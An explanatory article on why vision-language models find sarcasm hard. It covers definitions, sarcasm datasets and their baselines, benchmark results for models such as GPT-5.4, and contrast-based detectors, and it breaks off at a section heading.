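# Why sarcasm is hard for vision-language models

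## What sarcasm is and what a model must do to understand it

Sarcasm is mockery or criticism in which a speaker says one thing and means another, usually by praising what they want to condemn. People signal it with tone of voice, a straight face or a picture that does not fit the words. Several vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text together and answer in text, do badly on tests of sarcasm, and researchers disagree about why.

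Sarcasm is a form of irony, a category in which Gibbs and Colston, in *Irony and Thought*, also include hyperbole, understatement and rhetorical questions. Irony also covers events that nobody meant as a remark, such as a memory expert forgetting where his car is, an example repeated in Giora's *Irony* (1998). Ridicule seems to be what makes an ironic remark sarcastic. In *The Differential Role of Ridicule in Sarcasm and Irony*, Lee and Katz (1998) reported two experiments in which one group of students rated how good an example of sarcasm a remark was, and another group rated the same remark as an example of irony. Changing the amount of ridicule changed the sarcasm ratings but not the irony ratings.

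Some psychologists go further and require a victim. Fanari, Melogno and Fadda (2023), in *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children*, hold that sarcasm always targets a specific person. By that definition, a bitter joke about the weather hardly counts. Giora, however, uses "sarcasm" and "verbal irony" to mean the same thing, and the people who build sarcasm tests for computers use the word about as loosely. The loose sense is the one that matters for models because the labels are based on it.

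The literal meaning of a remark is what its words mean at face value. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants the audience to understand, which in sarcasm is usually a negative judgement. Giora lists counterexamples to the classical theory, which defined the intended meaning as the opposite of the literal one. For example, someone who watches a customer rage at a shop assistant and murmurs "You can tell he is upset" is being ironic, even though the remark is true.

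### One caption, step by step

Suppose somebody posts a photo of a picnic table in floodwater with the caption "Perfect weather for a picnic". Researchers have long used similar examples. The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson used a remark about a lovely picnic day, made in the rain, and Verma, Meel and Vishwakarma (2026), in *HCIG*, open with "what a beautiful day" over a flooded street. A person gets the joke in about a second, but understanding it depends on at least six things.

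One requirement is understanding the scene. The viewer has to see a table and notice that water covers the ground where people would sit. A list of objects is not enough, because a photo of a picnic table beside a lake also contains a table and water, and the same caption would be sincere there.

The caption praises the weather as ideal for a particular purpose, and nothing in its five words marks them as sarcastic. Sperber and Wilson illustrate this with a woman who says "It's a lovely day for a picnic, indeed" happily when the sun shines and scornfully when it rains. *Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection in Twitter with Hierarchical Fusion Model* (Cai, Cai and Wan, 2019) gives the example of a tweet that reads "What a wonderful weather!" Readers can't be sure what the writer means until they see the dark clouds in the attached picture.

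The viewer must also know that people like to picnic on dry ground, which is in neither the photo nor the caption. This step is easy to overlook because almost everyone has that knowledge. Similarly, a viewer must know that cricket is a summer game to see the sarcasm in "Perfect weather for cricket" over a snowy field. Sometimes the viewer needs to know what the speaker in particular wants. Giora reports a variant in which a farmer in a drought-stricken region praises the lovely picnic weather on a hot day. The remark is literally true, but it is ironic because the farmer needs rain.

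With those three things, the viewer can notice that the caption praises conditions the photo shows to be hopeless. Researchers call such a contradiction incongruity. The contradiction here depends on what picnics require, whereas a caption such as "a dry table" would contradict the photo directly.

A caption can also clash with its image by accident. A scheduling program might attach a caption written for last week's sunny photo to today's photo of a flood. The image, words and contradiction would be the same as in a sarcastic post, but there would be no sarcasm because nobody intended the contradiction. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tests this distinction by pairing each image with a sarcastic caption, a plain description and a description of some other picture.

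So the viewer has to judge that the author meant the clash to be noticed. The same judgement separates sarcasm from a kind lie. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* discusses a speaker who praises a T-shirt that they cannot possibly like. To recognise the sarcasm, the listener must grasp that the speaker knows that the listener knows the praise is insincere. In the picnic post, the author chose the photo, knows that viewers can see the water, and so cannot expect them to believe the caption. This reasoning draws on what psychologists call Theory of Mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and attitudes to others and to reason from them. But according to the same article, people may often get by with shallower processing instead of going through the whole chain every time.

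Finally, the model must identify the author's attitude. "The weather is bad" is at most part of the intended meaning, since the photo already shows that. The author is disappointed and is making fun of the situation, and perhaps of their own planning.

Fanari and colleagues give a similar list of what human listeners need: the speaker's intention, the mismatch, the broken social norm, and the context that speaker and listener share. They do not present it as a fixed sequence, and psychologists still disagree about whether people work out the literal meaning first. A correct reading likewise depends on the six steps, but a model need not take them one at a time.

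### How a vision-language model gets from a picture to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a language model that writes the text, and a module that connects the two (Wang, Zhang and Jing, 2025, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?*). Software first cuts the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the image into a grid of small patches. Verma and colleagues' sarcasm classifier prepares its input this way, shrinking each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cutting it into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the connecting module converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image of the flooded table, the caption and the user's question as one sequence. It computes a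 probability for every token that could come next, outputs one, and repeats. A general-purpose model has no separate part that looks for sarcasm, so anything it infers about the picnic or the writer's intention comes from this same computation.

The question is usually short. *Say What You Know* (2026) tells the model to judge from both the image and the text, warns it not to decide from negative sentiment or a single word, and asks it to answer A (not sarcastic) or B (sarcastic), followed by a brief reason. Testing a model with only instructions, without worked examples or special training, is called zero-shot testing.

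Mukhametsharip and colleagues ask for "Yes" or "No" and also look at the probabilities behind the word. Their score is

s = log P(Yes) − log P(No),

where each P adds up the probabilities of the tokens that amount to that answer. If a model gives "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and a positive score means sarcastic. A model that gives them 0.51 and 0.49 produces the same word with a score of only 0.04. The score therefore separates a confident verdict from a coin toss, which the bare answer cannot do.

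All of this concerns sarcasm detection, the task of deciding whether an item is sarcastic. Sarcasm explanation is the task of saying in words what the item means and why. Wang and colleagues tested explanation on 352 sarcastic posts from a collection called MORE, for which people had written explanations averaging about 15 words. They scored the models with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which mainly measure word overlap with the human explanations. These measures are crude, because a good explanation may use different words from the human one. "The poster is complaining about terrible weather" is a decent account of the picnic post, but it shares only the word "the" with "the author hates having a picnic in a flood". Detection is easier to score but shows less about what a model understands, because a model can answer "sarcastic" for a bad reason.

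### MMSD, MMSD2.0 and MUStARD

Most published results on images come from one collection of Twitter posts, MMSD, which Cai and colleagues released in 2019. It holds 24,635 English tweets with pictures, of which 2,409 form the test set. The researchers labeled a tweet sarcastic if its user had added a hashtag such as #sarcasm, and not sarcastic otherwise. They removed tweets that contained web links, used "sarcasm" or "irony" as ordinary words, or included words that often accompany sarcasm, such as "humor". They then checked the labels of the development and test sets by hand, but not those of the training set. If the picnic post had lacked its hashtag, it could have entered the training set labeled as not sarcastic.

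Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023) corrected MMSD in *MMSD2.0*. They deleted the hashtags and emoji from the text, because these gave away the answer, and hired annotators to recheck every post that MMSD counted as not sarcastic. The annotators labelled each post "sarcasm", "not sarcasm" or "undecided", and three experts settled the undecided ones. The number of sarcastic posts in the test set rose from 959 to 1,037. Researchers still use both versions (Verma and colleagues reported results on the original in 2026), so two scores "on MMSD" may be based on different text and labels.

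*Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUStARD, a collection of 690 television clips, mostly from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Each item has video, sound, a transcript, the speaker's name and the dialogue that leads up to the line to be judged. The line lasts about five seconds on average and the lead-up about fourteen. In one clip Joey asks "Did you call the cops?", Rachel says that they took the woman to lunch, and Chandler answers "Ah! Your own brand of vigilante justice." Chandler's line makes little sense without the lead-up. In other clips the clue is a compliment spoken in an indifferent voice, or an alarmed sentence from someone whose face shows no alarm. A vision-language model can use the frames and the transcript, but only an omni-modal model, which also accepts sound, can hear the voice.

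Half of the MUStARD clips are sarcastic, by design. Two graduate students labelled 6,365 clips, with a third annotator to settle disagreements, and only 345 were sarcastic. Castro and colleagues kept those and drew an equal number from the rest. *Spoken in jest, detected in earnest* (Gao, Nayak and Coler, 2025) gives a length of 3.68 hours for MUStARD and 7.36 hours for MUStARD++, a later version with added emotion labels.

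### Accuracy, F1 and the model that always gives the same answer

Accuracy is the share of items that a model labels correctly. An accuracy figure means little without the constant-answer baseline, which is the score of a program that gives the same answer every time. On the full pool of television clips, a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would have reached 94.6%.

F1 is an attempt to do better. It combines precision, the share of the items a model calls sarcastic that really are, with recall, the share of the truly sarcastic items that it finds. With TP for sarcastic items found, FP for false alarms and FN for sarcastic items missed,

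F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The original MMSD test set has 959 sarcastic posts and 1,450 others. A program that always answers "not sarcastic" is right on 1,450 of the 2,409 posts, an accuracy of 60.2%, but its F1 is zero because it finds no sarcastic posts. A program that always answers "sarcastic" has an accuracy of only 39.8%, but its recall is perfect and its precision is 39.8%, so its F1 is 1,918 / 3,368, or 56.9 on a 0-to-100 scale. The same arithmetic gives the baselines for the other two collections.

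| Collection | Sarcastic / other | Accuracy, always "not sarcastic" | Accuracy, always "sarcastic" | F1, always "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSD test set | 959 / 1,450 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 56.9 |
| MMSD2.0 test set | 1,037 / 1,372 | 57.0% | 43.0% | 60.2 |
| MUStARD, all clips | 345 / 345 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7 |

These F1 figures are for the sarcastic class alone. Some researchers, including Verma and colleagues, report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the two classes. On MMSD, the macro-F1 of the program that always answers "sarcastic" falls to 28.5. The two measures are easy to confuse, but their scores are not comparable.

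Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, zero-shot on the MMSD test posts, and it scored 41.1% accuracy and an F1 of 57.4. Both numbers are within two points of the scores of a program that always answers "sarcastic". If the F1 is for the sarcastic class, the two numbers together imply that the model called roughly 2,370 of the 2,409 posts sarcastic.

### Where the difficulty might lie

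Researchers attribute these failures to different steps of the picnic example. Many focus on noticing the clash, and suppose that a model can recognize both the flood and the praise without comparing them. Others think the hard part is judging that the author meant the clash to be noticed and naming the attitude behind it, which requires Theory of Mind. A third group blames a lack of background knowledge, such as what picnic weather should be like, especially when the custom is less widely shared than picnics. The trouble may also start with reading the scene, if models answer largely from the caption and make little use of the photo, or of the voice in a television clip. Wang and colleagues blame both weak vision and a lack of conceptual knowledge. Some of the measured failures may instead come from mislabeled data, since a model that understood the picnic post perfectly would still be marked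 wrong if the dataset labeled the post sincere.

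## How well language and vision-language models handle sarcasm so far

Models do best on sarcasm in plain text. In September 2025, 19 of 59 cheap language models recognised at least 90% of a set of difficult sarcastic posts. Results are worse for posts that combine words and pictures. GPT-5.4 labels 71% to 74% of such posts correctly. It appears to be the newest OpenAI model with published scores on them. Several small open models do no better than a program that always gives the same answer.

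### Sarcasm in text alone

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, built a test called ContentBench to find out whether cheap models could replace the people who sort texts into categories for social scientists. It contains 1,000 invented social-media posts about academic papers, each about 80 words long. The models had to label each post as sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, a neutral question, or a description of a standard procedure. The prompt defined sarcastic critique as criticism that uses positive language in an ironic tone.

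GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half of the posts, under instructions to make them easy for a human expert and hard for a language model. In one post, the writer is "deeply impressed" by a trial in which two minutes of mindfulness raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. A reader who knows how small that gain is can see that the praise is sarcastic. Only 11 of the 59 models labelled the post correctly, and the rest took it for genuine praise.

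Haman gave every post to three strong models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and kept it only if all three chose the same label. Half of the collection has 100 posts per category. The other half is 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, got wrong.

On those 500 hard posts, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the sarcasm every time, GPT-4o-mini 25.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 4.6% of the time. Within a model family, larger versions did much better than smaller ones. Google's Gemma 3 reached 96.6% with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 53.4% with 12 billion and 1.0% with 4 billion. GPT-5 Mini, the next size up from Nano, reached 99.0%. Fourteen of the 59 models scored below 10%.

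The weakest models read the praise literally rather than guessing, since random guessing among five categories would give 20%. A model that took all sarcasm for genuine praise but sorted everything else perfectly would get a macro-F1 of 0.733 on the balanced half. GPT-5 Nano got 0.717, and Qwen2.5 7B, which recognised none of the 500 hard posts, got 0.723. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.992 on the balanced half, so it did not earn its perfect score on the hard half by calling everything sarcastic.

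The unanimity rule leaves out borderline posts, but Haman discarded only 18 of 518 candidates for the balanced half. More seriously, it leaves out any sarcasm that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1 fails to detect, because one dissenting vote excludes a post. ContentBench therefore cannot show where the strongest models of 2025 go wrong, and a score of 100% means complete agreement with them. Haman checked all 1,000 labels by hand but did not compare them with the judgements of trained human coders. The sarcastic posts also all use exaggerated praise for weak evidence. A model that reliably detects this might still miss an ironic remark that is literally true, or one that makes sense only to people who know the speaker.

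Gemini 2.5 Flash may have had an advantage because it comes from the same family as one of the models that wrote and judged the posts. That can't fully explain its result, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also recognised all 500.

### Seven open models on captioned images

*Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Basnet, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on images with captions. Gemma3 has 27 billion parameters, while the others whose size the study gives have between 2.7 and 7 billion. The researchers drew 3,000 posts at random from MMSD2.0 and 3,000 from SarcNet, a collection of 3,335 posts in English and Chinese, and asked the models whether each post was sarcastic, yes or no. The table gives the share of correct answers in the zero-shot test. The last two rows are baselines that always give the same answer, calculated from the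 number of sarcastic and other posts in each full collection.

| Model | SarcNet | MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 67% | 64% |
| Gemma3 | 66% | 60% |
| PaliGemma | 57% | 56% |
| LLaVA | 57% | 46% |
| BLIP2 | 43% | 53% |
| OpenFlamingo | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen-VL | 43% | 51% |
| Always "sarcastic" | 56% | 47% |
| Always "not sarcastic" | 44% | 53% |

On both collections, BLIP2 and OpenFlamingo score within about a point of the baseline that always answers "not sarcastic", and Qwen-VL scores within two. LLaVA scores within about a point of the baseline that always answers "sarcastic" on both, much as it did in Wang and colleagues' test on MMSD. These matches are unlikely to be luck, because the two collections have opposite majorities, but they don't prove that a model gave the same answer every time. Only InstructBLIP and Gemma3 clearly beat both baselines on both collections.

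Basnet and colleagues also tried giving the models solved examples before the question. With one example, Gemma3's score rose from 60% to 73% on MMSD2.0, the best result in the study, but only from 66% to 67% on SarcNet. OpenFlamingo rose from 43% to 64% on SarcNet with one example and fell back to 56% with more. InstructBLIP's scores hardly changed. The researchers concluded that extra examples do not reliably improve results.

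Basnet and colleagues tested sarcasm explanation on a third collection, MuSE, which has 3,510 sarcastic posts with explanations written by people. They scored the models' explanations with CLIPScore, which uses a separate model called CLIP to measure how well a text matches an image, and subtracted the score of the human explanation. LLaVA scored highest, at +1.97, and Qwen-VL lowest, at −7.14. Gemma3, which was best at detecting sarcasm, scored −2.06. They infer that a model can be good at detecting sarcasm without being good at explaining it.

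That inference is shaky, because CLIPScore gives higher scores to text that describes the image. For the flooded picnic, "a picnic table stands in water" would probably score higher than "the author is fed up with the weather", though only the second explains the sarcasm. LLaVA may have done well just by describing the pictures. The published prompt template for this task also has a slot for the human explanation, so the models may have been given the answer.

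### Posts with several images

*MMSD3.0* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,833 tweets and Amazon reviews with two to four images each. In one post, the sarcasm comes from placing a photo of the activist Laura Loomer beside Count von Count from *Sesame Street*, and neither picture is enough without the other. Unlike the original MMSD, *MMSD3.0* did not use hashtags to find or label the sarcasm. Nine graduate students labelled the posts, with two students labelling each one. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

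The test set has 634 sarcastic posts and 990 non-sarcastic ones, so a program that always answers "not sarcastic" is right 61.0% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B, prompted without examples, got 61.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-32B 71.9% and GPT-4o 72.6%. CIRM, the researchers' own detector, trained on 7,583 posts from the same collection, got 85.2%. Older detectors trained on the same posts got between 77.6% and 82.2%.

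However, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, also beat GPT-4o after being trained on only the text of the posts, reaching 80.0%. The best classifier trained on only the images reached 64.1%. Much of the detectors' lead therefore comes from training on the collection's own labels, and less from combining images with text.

MMSD3.0 also contains sarcasm written by a model. Zhao and colleagues included it because they reasoned that machine-written posts are now common on both sites. They took the images from 1,444 real posts, had Qwen2.5-VL-32B write three sarcastic texts for each set of images, and had GPT-4o pick the best one. Every system did better on these posts than on the real ones. Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised sarcasm in 95.7% of the posts it had written but labelled only 68.9% of the real posts correctly. GPT-4o's figures were 82.6% and 71.3%.

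Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because the machine-written posts are all sarcastic and the real ones are mixed. Judging from the published accuracies, the test set contains about 190 machine-written posts. On the remaining real posts, a program that always answers "not sarcastic" would be right about 69% of the time, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-32B and only two points below GPT-4o. Both models still separate sarcastic from sincere posts to some degree, since their macro-F1 on the real posts is about 67, against about 41 for the constant answer.

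### Newer models on images

The most recent scores are from *SEAF* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested several newer models on MMSD3.0 without giving them examples. GLM-4.6V did best at 75.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 73.9%, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 72.4%, Qwen3.7-Max at 72.3% and ByteDance's Doubao-seed-2.0-pro at 71.1%. GPT-4o had scored 72.6% a year earlier. The paper's own trained detector, also called SEAF, reached 86.8%.

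Scores on single-image posts have also barely changed. *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-5.4 at 71.05% on the original MMSD dataset, and *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports 71.04% for the much older GPT-4V.

Accuracy hides what kind of mistakes these models make. Guo and colleagues and Wan and colleagues report macro-recall, the average of the recall on sarcastic posts and the recall on the others. With the number of posts in each class, that is enough to separate the two. If R is macro-recall, A is accuracy, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of sarcastic and other posts, and N is their sum, then the share of sarcastic posts found is

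r₁ = (2R·n₀ − A·N) / (n₀ − n₁).

On MMSD2.0, GPT-5.4 caught about 97% of the sarcastic posts but wrongly flagged about 45% of the others as sarcastic. These rates are calculated from its accuracy (72.85%) and its average recall across the two classes (75.78%) on the test set's 1,037 sarcastic and 1,372 non-sarcastic posts.

The table also includes two models from *CFMS* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,796 Chinese posts. *CFMS* and *Focus on What You Need* both report precision and recall for the sarcastic class directly.

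| Collection | Model | Accuracy | Sarcastic posts found | Other posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSD | GPT-4V | 71.0% | 97% | about 45% |
| MMSD | GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 97% | about 46% |
| MMSD2.0 | GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 97% | about 45% |
| CFMS (Chinese) | GPT-4o | 70.2% | 96% | about 50% |
| CFMS (Chinese) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 95% | about 50% |
| MMSD3.0 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 72% | about 27% |
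| MMSD3.0 | GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 43% | about 7% |

On single-image posts, the large models miss almost no sarcasm, but they also label as sarcastic nearly half of the posts that the annotators considered sincere. GPT-5 Nano made the opposite mistake in ContentBench. The large models' false positives matter for the competing explanations because a model that could not notice a clash between caption and picture would be expected to miss sarcasm, not to find too much of it.

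GPT-5.4 had almost the same rate of false alarms on MMSD2.0, which has corrected labels, as on the original dataset. This suggests that mislabelled posts explain few of the false alarms. The way researchers gather posts may matter more. Zhang and colleagues found their Chinese posts by searching for words such as "sarcasm" and "irony", so even the sincere posts come from places where people were discussing or posting sarcasm.

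On MMSD3.0, GPT-5.4 instead misses more than half of the sarcastic posts. A different team ran that test, and the wording of its prompt may have made the model more cautious. The material also differs, since product reviews are longer than tweets and often mix praise with complaint. The same model can label far too many posts sarcastic on one dataset and too few on another, even though its accuracy on the two differs by no more than three points.

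A single example can also shift a model's threshold for calling a post sarcastic. When Zhang and colleagues put one randomly chosen solved example before the question, GPT-4o's recall on the Chinese posts fell from 96% to 86%, while precision rose from 61% to 70% and accuracy from 70.2% to 76.4%. Because the example was random, it can't have taught the model much about any particular post. More likely, it showed the model how readily to call posts sarcastic.

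Large models look better when the task is to name what a sarcastic post is mocking. On the Chinese posts, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the target correctly 82.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71.0%. Small open models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the collection beat both at detection, with accuracies of 81% to 83%, but the best of them named the target correctly only 53.5% of the time. GPT-4o drafted the labels, which people then corrected, and it also judged whether the named targets matched. Gemini had neither role but still named targets more accurately than GPT-4o.

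Scores for free-form explanations differ less between models. In *CARGO-T*, Nandy, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026) asked models why satirical images were funny. On BERTScore, which compares the wording of two texts by similarity of meaning, GPT-4o got 0.867 and the small open model MiniCPM got 0.859. Either a small model explains satire about as well as GPT-4o, or the measure cannot detect the difference. The second explanation is more likely, given the gap in naming targets.

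Published tests of sarcasm in images lag well behind the models people use. Nandy and colleagues' study appeared in August 2026 and tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and MiniCPM. *SatireDecoder* (2025), a study of satire in pictures without text, compared its method with GPT-4, an early Gemini, Kosmos-2 and MiniGPT4. There appear to be no published scores on image-based sarcasm for GPT-6, Gemini 3 or 4, or any recent Claude model.

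Researchers have tested newer models on related problems. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) includes tests of two versions of GPT-5.6 on written satirical news, and *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) includes tests of Gemini 3 Flash Preview on spoken sarcasm. Neither paper shows how a current model would interpret the flooded picnic.

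### Which comparisons are fair

The better cheap models score near the ceiling on machine-written text, while BLIP2, LLaVA and similar small models score near chance on images. Large models score 70% to 75% on captioned images. The pictures may not explain the gap, because the text and image datasets also differ in where their posts and labels come from. ContentBench consists of machine-written posts on which three strong models agreed, while the image collections consist mostly of real posts labelled by people or hashtags. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also scores near the ceiling on the machine-written part of MMSD3.0, which has pictures. A fair comparison would need real posts with and without pictures, labelled in the same way.

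Comparisons between prompted models and trained detectors are also uneven. A detector trained on thousands of posts learns what the annotators of that collection counted as sarcasm and how often it occurs there, whereas a prompted model doesn't have this information. Wan and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They trained SEAF on MMSD3.0 and tested it on SarcNet without further training, where its accuracy was 67.4%. InstructBLIP, prompted with only a question, had about the same accuracy on SarcNet, though on a different selection of posts.

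SEAF could still tell sarcastic posts from sincere ones. Its AUROC on SarcNet, the probability that it scores a random sarcastic post higher than a random sincere one, was 84.3%. But the cut-off it had learned on MMSD3.0 worked badly on SarcNet. Prompted models may have the same problem, which would fit the swings in the table above, but testing that would require their underlying probabilities as well as their yes-or-no answers.

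Trained detectors can also have information that prompted models lack. CIRM can take an Amazon review's star rating as an optional input, and praise beside a one-star rating strongly suggests sarcasm. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues published for GPT-4o contains only the text and the images.

Some of the detectors' scores also vary between papers. Zhao and colleagues reported 92.1% for CIRM on MMSD2.0, but Wan and colleagues got 81.1% when they reran it. Guo and colleagues reported 89.7% for their own detector on the same collection, while Wan and colleagues list two versions of it at 83.1% and 83.9%. GPT-5.4, at 72.9%, is 17 to 19 points behind the originally reported scores and 8 to 11 points behind those in Wan and colleagues' paper.

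None of these studies reports how well people do on the same test posts, so it is unclear how much the best scores could still improve. Agreement between annotators is a rough guide. Kappa was 0.816 for MMSD3.0 but only 0.69 for the Chinese posts, where people who had studied the task still disagreed about a fair number of posts. A model that scores 85% on such labels may already be close to what one careful reader would score.

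## The view that the hard part is finding the contradiction

Most of the trained detectors that outscore GPT-5.4 on captioned images assume that sarcasm involves a contradiction, either between the words and the picture or between what happened and what should have happened. *Focus on What You Need* describes this as a general consensus among researchers who work on the problem. On this view, a model that takes "Perfect weather for a picnic" literally has failed to compare the praise with the flood. The usual explanation is that models learn about pictures from images paired with fitting captions, so they get a lot of practice at finding what a text and a picture share and little at finding where they disagree.

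### From text to pictures

The idea began in work on plain text. Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013), in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, noticed that many sarcastic tweets praise something unpleasant, as in "Oh how I love being ignored". Their program started with the word "love" and 175,000 tweets, 35,000 of which had a sarcasm hashtag. It collected the phrases that tended to follow "love" in the sarcastic tweets, then the expressions of praise that tended to appear near those phrases, and repeated both steps until it found nothing new. It ended with 239 unpleasant situations and 46 expressions of praise, and classified a tweet as sarcastic if it contained one of each close together.

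In *Harnessing Context Incongruity for Sarcasm Detection*, Joshi, Sharma and Bhattacharyya (2015) found that only about 11% of 18,141 sarcastic tweets contained both a positive and a negative word. More often the contradiction is implied, as when somebody professes to love a paper so much that "I made a doggy bag out of it". Their detector reached an F1 of 0.61 on a collection of 2,278 tweets, compared with 0.51 for the best result that Riloff and colleagues had reported. Only 506 of those tweets were sarcastic, so always answering "sarcastic" would score just 0.36. The detector's F1 of 0.888 on a larger collection is weaker evidence that it can detect sarcasm, because four fifths of those tweets were sarcastic and the constant answer would score 0.889.

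Schifanella, de Juan and colleagues (2016) studied sarcasm in posts with pictures in *Detecting Sarcasm in Multimodal Social Platforms*. One example is an Instagram post that complains of "rubbish weather" in Liverpool but shows a photo of beautiful weather. The researchers gave crowd workers only the text of 1,000 Instagram posts and 1,000 Tumblr posts, all with a sarcasm hashtag, and asked whether each text was sarcastic. Where most workers said no, the researchers collected new judgements with the picture included. In 37% of the Instagram posts and 45% of the Tumblr posts, the majority recognised the sarcasm only with the picture. This is good evidence that people often need both the text and the picture to recognise sarcasm.

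The detector that Schifanella and colleagues built did not measure contradiction, though. It listed which of 1,570 visual concepts a photo contained, combined that list with features of the text, and passed both to a classifier. Adding the list raised accuracy from 81.7% to 86.6% on the Instagram posts where people had needed the picture to recognize the sarcasm. The text-only version was already far more accurate than chance on posts whose text most people had not found sarcastic, so it must have used something other than what those readers were looking for.

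Cai and colleagues also fused words and pictures without measuring whether they disagreed. They added five descriptive words per image, such as "fork" and "meat" for a tweet about hospital cafeteria food, and reached 83.4% on MMSD, compared with 81.9% for text alone. Later researchers increasingly modelled the relation between text and image directly.

### Does training on matching captions hide the clash?

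Training on matched pairs works roughly as follows. Take a batch of images with their captions, and let s(i, i) be the similarity between image i and its own caption and s(i, j) its similarity to another image's caption. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *GDCNet*, use the penalty

max(0, m + s(i, j) − s(i, i)), with m = 0.2.

If an image scores 0.6 with its own caption and 0.5 with another image's caption, the penalty is 0.1, and training widens the gap between the scores until it is at least 0.2. The image of the flooded table is captioned "Perfect weather for a picnic", so this rule trains the model to match the sarcastic caption to the flood.

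Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PC-MNet*, find a similar bias in attention, the operation that sets how strongly one part of the input influences another. Standard attention gives more weight to parts that resemble each other, which they argue is wrong for sarcasm. Their detector for television clips uses vectors to represent how positive or negative each word, sound and video frame is. It subtracts the similarity between a word and a frame from one, then adds a multiple of the result to the attention score, so that contradictory frames get extra weight. In one clip, a speaker says something positive and rolls their eyes halfway through. Standard attention gave the most weight to the frames with a smile, while the modified version gave the most to the eye-roll.

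PC-MNet reached a macro-F1 of 81.6 and an accuracy of 82.5% on MUStARD, three F1 points ahead of the best earlier detector in the comparison. With standard attention, which lacks the contradiction term, its F1 fell to 76.3. But removing any of the other components that Li and colleagues tested lowered F1 by 3.5 to 6.2 points, so the contradiction term does not stand out from the others.

The argument from training also has a weakness. Standard attention compares learned projections of its inputs, not the raw vectors, so with suitable examples a model can learn to link "perfect" to flooded grass. Training a model to match captions to images may even help. Captions about perfect picnic weather presumably appear mostly with photos of sunshine, and a model that has learned this could recognize that a photo of a flood is a poor fit for such a caption.

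### How one detector works

HCIG, the detector from Verma and colleagues, is a complete example of the approach. Two encoders turn the caption into one vector per token and the photo into one vector per patch. A graph network then passes information between tokens and patches whose similarity exceeds 0.3, so each vector also reflects related parts of the post.

Next comes the comparison. For every token vector t and patch vector v, HCIG computes

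d = 1 − cos(t, v),

where cos(t, v) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so d runs from 0 to 2. A small trained network multiplies each d by a number between 0 and 1, which lets HCIG discount differences that did not go with sarcasm in the training data.

For each token, HCIG then averages the patches with weights proportional to e^d. A patch at distance 1.2 counts about 2.7 times as much as one at distance 0.2, so the average gives more weight to the parts of the photo that fit the word worst. HCIG compares the token with this average, combines the results across the caption, and repeats the procedure for groups of three tokens. It also compares the whole caption with the whole image. A classifier uses all three results to predict whether the caption and image are sarcastic.

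HCIG scored 85.7% on MMSD and 84.2% without its image branch, a difference of about 36 posts out of 2,384. Joining text and image features without measuring contradiction gave 84.4%.

### What the distance leaves out

A small example with invented numbers shows what d alone can and cannot do. Real vectors have hundreds of entries. Let v = (1, 0, 0) represent the photo of the flooded picnic table.

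| Caption | t | cos(t, v) | d | Sarcastic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A picnic table in floodwater" | (4, 3, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| "Perfect weather for a picnic" | (3, 4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| "Two cats asleep on a sofa" | (3, 0, 4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | no |

Any cut-off on d that flags the sarcastic caption also flags the caption about cats. With a real encoder, the cat caption would probably be further from the photo than the sarcastic one, which at least mentions a picnic. Raising the cut-off would then exclude the sarcastic caption first.

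The value of d also depends on where the contradiction lies. Because d compares the caption with the photo, it misses contradictions within the caption, as in "I love being ignored." It is better suited to captions that contradict the image, such as one from Schifanella and colleagues that mentions "crowds of people" over a photo of an empty room. Even then, it does not distinguish disagreement from a change of subject.

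The hardest case is an event that contradicts a norm. Guo and colleagues give the example of a photo taken in a hospital and captioned "just got over the flu now i 'm in the hospital fun". The caption fits the photo well, and the clash is between being in hospital and having fun. Riloff and colleagues point out that people recognise such situations as bad through cultural norms and stereotypes, usually without a negative word to guide them. The formula has no term for a norm, so d can reflect one only if the encoder has learned it. The same is true of the picnic post.

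### Sarcasm without a clash, and clashes without sarcasm

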